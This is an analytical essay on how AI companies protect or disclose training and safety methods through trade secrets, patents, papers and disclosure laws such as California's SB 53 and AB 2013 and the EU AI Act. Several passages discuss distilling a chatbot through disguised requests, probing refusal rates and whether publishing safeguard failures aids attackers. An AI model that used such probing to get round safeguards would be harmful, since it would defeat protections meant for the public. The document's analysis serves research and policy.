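A company without a non-compete has to show that someone took or used a particular secret. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by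 OpenAI itself.

xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

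That leaves companies free to ask recruits a lot in interviews. xAI had also sued an engineer who intended to join OpenAI, and such a claim is easier to bring because the company can look for copied files on its own systems. But winning against a former employee doesn't get the secret back from a rival that has already learned it.

A company that can show theft may still be unable to show that the rival used what it got. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden asks how xAI could have proved that a particular stolen file or method had shaped any of OpenAI's models. Patent owners face the same problem with training methods, because rivals train their models in private. Unlike a patent owner, the holder of a secret must also prove that the rival didn't work out the method independently.

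### Theft

The most fully documented theft from a leading AI company is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to his own Google Cloud account over the year from May 2022. They later raised the number to more than 1,000. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left the company.

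The files described Google's technology for training large models, including its own AI chips, the systems that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Rivals couldn't have learned this from Google's products. While Ding still worked at Google, a Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to train large AI models.

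A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out those counts, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

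On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count had carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

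A disorganized thief copied files from Google for a year, so a careful one could presumably take more. The case doesn't show how common such thefts are, because courts see only the thieves who are caught. Nor does it show that the theft helped anyone build a better model. To use the documents, a company would also have needed chips, engineers and money.

In October 2026, prosecutors also charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room. They accuse him of hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A court has ordered him to stay in custody. He has not been convicted.

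### Independent discovery and distillation

A rival can also discover the same method independently, which trade secret law allows and the company cannot prevent. For example, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI, working separately, discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on, according to the companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026).

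Independent discovery is particularly damaging to a secret when the second inventor prefers to publish. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but didn't publish the details. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

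Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a paper describing its training. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers to math and programming problems, and the model had learned on its own to reason at greater length. Any company could now use DeepSeek's method, whether or not it was the one OpenAI had used.

OpenAI suspected another explanation and told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, it denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, according to Nature's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (2025). It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which could include text written by OpenAI's models.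 An outside reviewer told Nature that he couldn't be certain, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without distillation.

Distillation differs from the other leaks because the rival copies what a model does without learning how the company trained it. A rival could reproduce the effect of the refusal method by sending the chatbot thousands of disguised requests, collecting the replies and training its own model to respond the same way. It would get much of the benefit even if the company kept its training method secret. The company can limit how much each customer uses the model, close suspicious accounts or hide part of the output, as OpenAI did with o1, but it still has to show customers the answers.

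The law is unclear too. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing products. A rival could say that studying a product's answers is reverse engineering, which trade secret law permits. The model's developer could reply that opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation, one of the improper means the law forbids.

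On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

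The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. OpenAI has applied for patents that involve distilling a large model into a smaller one. But OpenAI was distilling its own models, and the American complaint is about companies distilling other companies' models in violation of the owners' terms.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Other laboratories reproduced much of DeepSeek's approach from the published R1 paper, which supports the second view to some extent. That doesn't settle the question for the six companies in 2026, because outsiders haven't seen their training data.

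## What outsiders can check when a safety method is patented, published or kept secret

Regulators, academic researchers and customers usually can't learn a company's methods as rivals can, by hiring its staff or training on its model's outputs. To learn about a safeguard, they rely on what the company discloses and what they can find out by testing the product.

### Five questions about a safeguard

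An outsider who wanted to judge the refusal method would have five questions:

1. What is the method? She would want to know about the disguised requests, the pairs, the two penalties and the ratio.
2. Does it work? The answer needs two numbers, because a chatbot can refuse every dangerous request by refusing nearly everything.
3. Does the company use it? The researchers may have tried the method on a small model and never applied it to the chatbot that customers use.
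4. How does it fail? A method that works well on average may still fail on some subjects or in some languages.
5. May other companies adopt it?

Outsiders may learn nothing about one question from a good answer to another. For example, the company could describe the method perfectly but have stopped using it a year ago.

| Question | Patent | Paper | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the method? | Yes, in enough detail for a skilled person to use it | As much as the authors include | No |
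| Does it work? | Usually not | Often, from the company's own tests | Only what outsiders learn by testing the product |
| Does the company use it? | No | Only if the authors say so | Only if the company says so |
| How does it fail? | Rarely | Sometimes | Only what outsiders learn by testing the product |
| May others adopt it? | After grant, only with a licence until the patent expires | Yes, unless a patent covers it | Yes, if they can discover it themselves |

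Testing the product can reveal a lot even when the method is secret. A researcher could send the chatbot a thousand disguised requests and count the refusals. That would measure how well the whole product refuses, but not whether the paired training is the reason, because the company might also run a separate filter that blocks some requests before the chatbot sees them. Outsiders couldn't tell the filter's refusals from the chatbot's.

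### OpenAI's content classifier

OpenAI's content-moderation classifier is described in a paper and a patent application and is also available to the public as a service, so outsiders can compare what each lets them check. The classifier estimates how likely text is to be harmful, and developers use it to screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built its system for detecting undesired content. The main problem was that harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so labeling random prompts would have produced almost no examples of it to train on.

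The researchers used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose its next training examples, to find more harmful text. The classifier scored a large random sample of text from OpenAI's customers, with personal information masked. People then labelled the texts it rated as probably harmful, those with the most uncertain scores, and some random ones. The researchers retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. In a three-round experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

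To find wrong labels, the researchers also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had each model check the labels on the other half. They audited some of the labels a model disagreed with, and if more than 30% of those were wrong, people relabelled all of them.

The paper also gives the training settings and reports some things that didn't work. For example, adding a large amount of machine-written text without checking its labels made the classifier worse. Such results can save other developers months, but patent applicants have no particular reason to include them.

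The researchers measured the classifier's errors with a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts it flags). The classifier scored 0.97 on sexual content but only 0.62 on harassment.

These scores come from a test set of public and machine-written text, which OpenAI released. OpenAI withheld a second test set, made of customers' text, for privacy and legal reasons. The choice of test set matters because a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a filter catches 90% of self-harm prompts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a test set where half the texts involve self-harm, about 99% of its flags would be correct. If 400 of a million real prompts involved self-harm, it would flag 360 of those and about 10,000 others, so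 fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

The paper gives scores on customers' text for some experimental versions. The best version scored 0.94 on sexual content and 0.48 on harassment. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, but the scores suggest that harassment was also hard to detect in real use.

The paper also reports failures. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers added 69,000 examples built from templates, in which the same insulting sentence was sometimes about a group of people and sometimes about an object such as a blanket. The classifier's performance score on hateful content rose from 0.42 to 0.55, but some bias remained, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested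 the classifier on them.

The patent application, US 2024/0362421, seems to add little to this. PatentVest describes cleaning, repeated retraining and a check for loaded words, which closely resemble steps in the paper. Its summary includes no test scores, and PatentVest calls the Whisper patent the only thoroughly evidenced filing in OpenAI's portfolio. PatentVest also links the application to OpenAI's moderation service, but that is its own interpretation. Many of OpenAI's patents avoid product names and call the company's model a "generative response engine".

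OpenAI's public moderation service lets outsiders measure its errors. *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced the service, free for developers, alongside the paper and the test set. Developers submit text and receive a score for each category, so researchers can test the service on text that OpenAI did not choose.

But the service no longer runs the classifier in the paper. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI introduced a replacement that is built on GPT-4o and also accepts images. Access to the older text-only models ended in October 2025, according to a developer's note by toddviola (2025) on the website of the software project Drupal. According to its developer guide, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so even a careful outside test may soon be out of date.

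OpenAI published scores for the replacement in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A table there compares them with the 2022 scores for the categories that both documents cover.

| Category | 2022 classifier | GPT-4o-based replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Threatening hate | 0.73 | 0.71 |
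| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Graphic violence | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The replacement did much better on harassment and violence and slightly worse on hate and sexual content, but the comparison is only approximate. Although OpenAI cites the same public test set in both documents, the newer scores include categories that the 2022 set didn't label, such as advice on committing crimes, so at least some of the test data must be different. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the 2022 set in training, since it has been online for years.

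The 2026 document describes the training data only in general terms and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details. The 2022 paper, which covers a model that has since been retired, is therefore still the best public account of how OpenAI trains its current model.

It is even harder to find out which classifier protects ChatGPT. In its transparency report for 2024, which EU law requires, OpenAI says it applies "a specially trained version" of the public service to shared ChatGPT conversations and to custom chatbots that users build. Outsiders can't test that version separately. Semafor had already reported, in *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?*, that OpenAI was using GPT-4 to enforce its content policies. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page listed classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools, but didn't explain where the company uses each one.

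| | Paper (2022) | Patent application (public since 2024) | Public service (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, selection, labelling and cleaning, plus a public test set, but not customers' text | How the method cleans the data | General terms only |
| Training procedure | Steps, settings and experiments, including some that failed | The repeated cleaning and retraining | The base model's name, with a reference to the paper for more |
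| Measured error | Scores by category and known biases | Probably little or nothing | Scores by category, and outsiders can run their own tests |
| Deployment | Says the model is available through the public service | Probably names no product | A different version covers parts of ChatGPT |

An outsider with only the patent application would know the outline of one training method. With all three, she would know how OpenAI trained a classifier in 2022 and how well a later one performs on text she chooses, but not how much harmful text gets past the safeguards in ChatGPT. Outsiders would normally know less than this about a safeguard, because companies usually publish less than OpenAI has about this classifier.

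### Why a valid patent can leave so much out

Patent examiners don't run experiments, and the legal tests they apply don't require evidence that an invention works better than the alternatives. An invention can meet the test of usefulness even if it is worse than what people already use.

In the United States, an inventor doesn't need to have built an invention to patent it, as long as the application describes it fully. The application may include "prophetic" examples, which give results the inventor expects but has not obtained, as long as it doesn't present them as real. A company could therefore patent the refusal method before training any model with it.

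The IPKat points out that a patent on a model need not include the model's code. The OpenAI patents it examined describe architecture and training only broadly, with examples of use. Such a description can satisfy the enablement requirement if a skilled engineer could fill in the rest without too much trial and error. A reviewer would rather have the code, because two engineers could follow the same description and build classifiers with very different error rates.

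The law doesn't require a company to use its patented invention or to say whether it does. A company that sells a patented product can put the patent number on the product or on a web page, and may recover less in damages for infringement if it doesn't. This marking would help a reviewer connect patents to products, but the rule doesn't apply to patents that cover only methods, as many training patents would.

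Applicants can't add new technical material after filing a patent application, so the patent can't report a failure the company discovers later. The refusal method's patent would still describe the 2028 version in 2048. A paper is also fixed once posted, but its authors can easily publish another, and a system card comes out with each new model.

One advantage of a patent over a blog post is that a court can refuse to enforce the patent if the applicant deliberately misled the patent office about something important. A company therefore has a legal reason to be truthful in what it includes. It doesn't have to include test results, though OpenAI did for Whisper.

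### Whether people learn from patents

Even an incomplete patent could be useful if engineers read it and build on it. This is hard for economists to test because they can't normally compare a patented invention with what would have happened if it had stayed secret. American national security law has created something close to that comparison.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows certain applications to defence and other security agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor, whether a private individual or a government contractor, to keep the invention secret, and it withholds publication and the patent. Inventors can claim compensation for damage caused by the order, but those who break it can lose the right to a patent and face a fine or prison.

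In peacetime a secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Trading Secrets' *Cloaked in Secrecy* (2023), a legal blog post about whether such orders could hide alien technology, notes that they can last for decades. Once the government lifts the order, the patent office can grant the patent. Researchers can then see when the inventor filed and read the text that the order kept from the public.

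In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) used a two-level procedure to match patents that had been under secrecy orders with comparable ones that had not. They measured how many later inventions built on each by counting citations from later patents and by checking how similar the later patents' wording was to the original's, which can detect related work even when it cites nothing.

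The researchers found a large negative relationship between secrecy orders and follow-on inventions on both measures. The second measure is important because citations would be scarce during an order anyway, since nobody can cite a document they can't see. The gap persisted after the government lifted the orders. The researchers suggest that a generation of inventions was lost, presumably because engineers who could have built on the secret work had moved on to other problems.

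The economist Daniel Gross found similar effects for an earlier programme. Between 1940 and 1945 the patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarizes his study. Secret patents filed in 1945, most of which became public within months, received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have stayed secret for five years. Part of that gap could reflect other differences between the two years, such as which technologies mattered after the war.

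Gross also reports, in VoxEU's *The manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy*, that new terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. So secrecy kept the ideas from spreading, which makes it more plausible that disclosure would have helped others.

These studies are stronger evidence that disclosure matters than that patent documents do. A secrecy order hides the patent, but it also stops the inventor from publishing a paper, giving a talk or selling a product that reveals the invention, and later inventors might have learned most from those. The orders also delay the inventor's patent rights, which could reduce her investment in improving the invention. In military fields, some follow-on inventions may be secret and so missing from the data. Each of these effects could make patents look more useful to readers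 than they are.

The effect is probably weaker still in AI. AI researchers mostly read papers, and the paper on OpenAI's classifier was public about two years before the patent application. A training method that dates quickly may have lost more than half its usefulness by the time an application becomes public. Some companies also discourage their engineers from reading patents, because a US court can award up to triple damages for knowing infringement.

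The managers in the Yale survey thought patents disclosed too much in some industries, so their rivals must have been learning something from them. Patents on AI training may inform outsiders in the same way, particularly when a company has published nothing else. But a safety researcher who wants others to use a method would do much better to post a paper.

### Whether a patent could keep others from using a safety method

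A patent can make a safety method easier to learn while limiting who may use it. Suppose the company with the refusal method gets its patent in 2030, and a smaller rival reads it and wants to train its own chatbot the same way. The rival would need a licence, which US law generally allows the owner to refuse. If the owner refused, the rival's customers would have a less safe chatbot, even though the method for improving it was public.

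Patents may discourage rivals from using safety methods more than other methods. Much of the benefit of a chatbot that won't help build a weapon goes to the public, so a rival earns little by adopting the method behind it. Anton and Yao's model implies that even a doubtful patent deters copying when the copier has little to gain, so a patent too weak to keep rivals from copying a profitable invention could still discourage them from using a safeguard.

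Markov and colleagues wrote that they wanted their work on OpenAI's classifier to provide a blueprint for others. A developer who followed it in 2023 could not have seen the patent application, which became public only in 2024. If the patent office grants a patent that covers the same steps, that developer will need permission to keep using them in the United States.

A patent owner can let others use a safety method by licensing it. Volvo patented the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use it for free. An AI company could do the same with a safety method and gain a reputation for it, or charge a modest fee. But the choice is the owner's, and it might prefer to keep the method exclusive so that it can advertise its chatbot as the only one that refuses the right requests.

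An open licence is more dependable than a general promise. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-classification models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users permission to use any OpenAI patents the models would otherwise infringe. A thenote.app summary of a VentureBeat article says OpenAI based the models on a tool it uses internally. The permission covers the released models but might not extend to a company that trains its own classifier by the same method. Some critics worry that wide use of these models would make OpenAI's views on safety the standard.

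OpenAI's pledge to use its patents only defensively offers some reassurance for other methods, but the exception for activities that harm OpenAI makes it a weak guarantee for a competitor.

Patents on training methods are hard to enforce, and a rival can look for a different method. Even if the patent owner wins in court, the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) requires a judge to consider the public interest before ordering the rival to stop. The judge might well let the rival keep using the safeguard and pay for it.

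Weak enforcement helps most when an organization is willing to take a legal risk. A large company with its own patents might take that risk, but a start-up or a university hospital might drop the method after one letter from a lawyer. Designing around the patent also takes time, and the substitute may not work as well.

For now, the danger that patents will keep others from using safety methods seems mostly theoretical. Lumenci had found no lawsuits over OpenAI's or Anthropic's patents as of September 2025, and secrecy blocks adoption more thoroughly than a patent does, since nobody can license a method they don't know exists. If a company wants a safeguard to spread, it can publish without applying for a patent, or patent the method and license it to everyone. Zentropi, which makes a rival to OpenAI's content classifier, released its model and says in *CoPE-B-A4B* that a paper gives the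 training recipe and evaluation for the whole family of models. Outsiders can run the model Zentropi describes, which they can't do with the version of OpenAI's classifier inside ChatGPT.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies also have a safety argument for secrecy. If they explain how a safeguard works and where it fails, people who want to get around it can read the explanation too.

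In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Computer security experts now largely agree, and use "security by obscurity" to criticize systems whose main protection is that nobody knows how they work.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this experience to AI. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on secrecy. A company that does so may become overconfident, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes. Someone else may still find and exploit a flaw that the company keeps quiet about.

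Security researchers have developed ways to limit the harm from openness. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it after a delay that gives the developer time to fix it. Many companies also pay people who report flaws. Academic conferences now routinely accept papers that describe attacks, though researchers expect such papers to also offer lessons or repairs. Hall, Mundahl and Park stress that these principles don't require a company to reveal every detail.

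The comparison between ciphers and AI has limits. A good cipher can be public because its security depends on a secret key, which its users can replace if it leaks. A content classifier has no such key, and its mistakes come from what it learned in training, so someone who finds a whole class of them can exploit it.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than software bugs. A programmer can often correct a bug with a few lines of code, and coordinated disclosure relies on such a fix arriving. Retraining a classifier usually reduces a type of error without eliminating it, as happened with the biases in OpenAI's classifier. A company that waited for a complete fix might never publish, and one that published on a fixed schedule might describe a weakness that still existed. A company that has released its model's weights also can't update the copies other people already have.

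Hall, Mundahl and Park cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the problems they find. Attackers could study a small AI company's published safeguard closely while researchers ignore it.

Secrecy protects a public chatbot less than it protects a system that outsiders can't reach, because a determined attacker can learn a lot from the chatbot's answers without reading about its training. Keeping the training method secret mainly stops researchers and other developers from learning it.

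How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what it reveals. A description of the paired training and its ratio would help other developers a lot and attackers little. Overall refusal rates would help customers and regulators, with a small risk of showing attackers which subjects to focus on. A list of requests that still get past the chatbot would help attackers most, so the company has a good reason to share it only with trusted reviewers until it has retrained the model. OpenAI's 2022 paper mostly followed this pattern. It described the types of mistakes the classifier made and how the researchers had responded, and publishing it didn't stop OpenAI from offering the classifier to the public.

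The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for detailed accounts of failures that a company hasn't yet fixed. It is much weaker for withholding error rates or keeping quiet about whether a published safeguard is still in use.

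## How disclosure laws treat trade secrets

A company may have good reason to hide a training method from its rivals but not from a regulator. Under trade secret law, a company that shares information in confidence can keep its legal protection. A law can therefore require the company to publish a document with the sensitive parts removed, send the details privately to an authority, or let in an outside evaluator who has promised secrecy. California and the European Union (EU) combine these approaches in different ways. Elon Musk's xAI is asking a federal appeals court to limit what a state can make a company publish.

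### What SB 53 lets companies leave out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to prevent it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical weapon that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A framework would describe safeguards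 such as a method for training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents.

The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

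If the company's framework gives the ratio of dangerous to harmless training examples, the company could black out the number and explain that the passage contains a training setting rivals could copy. Readers would then know roughly what was missing. But SB 53 mostly requires summaries and descriptions of an approach, so the company could leave the ratio out of the framework. Because that is not a redaction, the company would not have to explain it.

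The company keeps the unredacted original, and no one else sees it automatically. The state attorney general would presumably have to ask for it during an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the top group. A materially false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith, so inventing a reason for a redaction could be risky.

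Employees may be a better check, since they know what was redacted. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends whistleblower protection as one answer to secrecy about algorithms. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the Act. This protection covers only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who found the ratio might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

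### The fight over California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the law has no trade secret exception. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve required topics, which include the data's sources or owners, its size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how and why they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data.

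The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, so a company can protect its secrets by being vague. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. The company with the refusal method would have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but the law doesn't expressly require it to disclose the ratio or the instructions to the model that wrote the examples.

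xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It posted a short disclosure the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, and argued that full compliance would. The company sets out its case in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Developers spend heavily to find good data that their rivals aren't using, and they would invest less if they had to reveal it. Customers care how a model performs, so the main readers of a dataset summary would be competitors looking for a "roadmap".

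xAI's trade secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. It also held that a company has little to complain about if it hands data to the government knowing that the law allows disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarette brands. AB 2013 reaches back to systems released since January 2022, so a company that gathered its data before 2024 can argue that it had no warning.

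On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter a great deal, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

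xAI came closer with its argument that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which a state can regulate if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under that test, but not the likelihood it needed to block the law now.

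The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remained in force.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could threaten laws beyond the one on training data, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while a trade secrets ruling would probably do less damage. This is partly because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which answers most of a trade secret claim. Redaction would not help if the court decided that states can rarely compel such disclosures at all. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, told Transformer that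 he expected the courts to lean towards the state.

### Whether anyone can check a claim of secrecy

Companies have good reason to want protection. The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys found that manufacturers relied heavily on secrecy to profit from new processes, and Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that people try to carry AI secrets abroad. A company can sue someone who steals its secrets. But if a law made it publish a training recipe, rivals and foreign governments would have it the same day, and the company couldn't sue them for reading it.

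The argument is much weaker for a high-level summary. S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group that supports California in the appeal, says xAI has already complied without apparent harm and has named no concrete burden. But xAI deliberately included little detail in its posted disclosure, so the lack of harm doesn't show how much a fuller one would harm the company.

Critics also object that companies can use secrecy to hide bad decisions as well as good methods. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat those who build and run AI systems as agents of the public, much as a company's managers are agents of its shareholders. An agent who decides what the public may see is tempted to hide its own bad decisions. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that regulators and courts should not take claims of trade secrecy at face value.

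Cofone and Strandburg propose that developers first disclose information that reveals little about their methods, such as error rates. If errors fall much more heavily on one group of people, or mostly in one direction, the developer would have to explain why, and a regulator could demand more information unless the developer justified keeping it secret. They mainly discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as screening job applicants, but they include generative AI. A chatbot developer could report how often its model answers dangerous requests and refuses harmless ones in each language. If the model refused harmless requests twice as often in Arabic as in English, the regulator would have a reason to ask about the training data.

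A company still can't prove that something is a valuable secret without describing it, and a public description would end the secrecy. To avoid this, courts let parties file sensitive details under seal, where the judge can read them but the public can't. xAI could have asked to describe its unusual datasets that way. A regulator can also review a secret privately to test a company's claim.

### Confidential reports to an authority

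California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents that leaves out companies' names and trade secrets.

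The office receives only a summary of each assessment, and the Act gives it no express power to demand the rest. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires far more. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture and size, its training methods and main design choices, the sources of its data and the computing power used. For the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, the provider must also document its safety evaluations and alignment work, which would have to include the refusal method. The provider must give the documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request.

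The Act has no redaction clause for these documents, but officials and anyone else involved in applying it must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it.

The EU also requires a public summary of training content, which should be broad in scope without being technically detailed. But under the Commission's July 2025 template, a large provider that collects text from websites must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took. Rivals would learn much more about where to look for data from that list than from the groupings in OpenAI's Californian summary.

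A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of the most powerful models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They also agree to publish summaries where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks, after removing anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. The code's transparency chapter asks signatories to keep old versions of their technical documentation for ten years after a model's release, twice as long as California requires for redacted material. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

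Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In the United States, federal officials have mostly seen unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information's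 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the framework protects companies' secrets, or what the government does with the information it gets.

An authority that collects many companies' methods is an attractive target for spies. The EU's rules reduce this risk because the AI Office normally receives a company's technical documentation only when it asks for it. The drawback is that the office may not read that documentation for years.

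### Outside evaluators bound to secrecy

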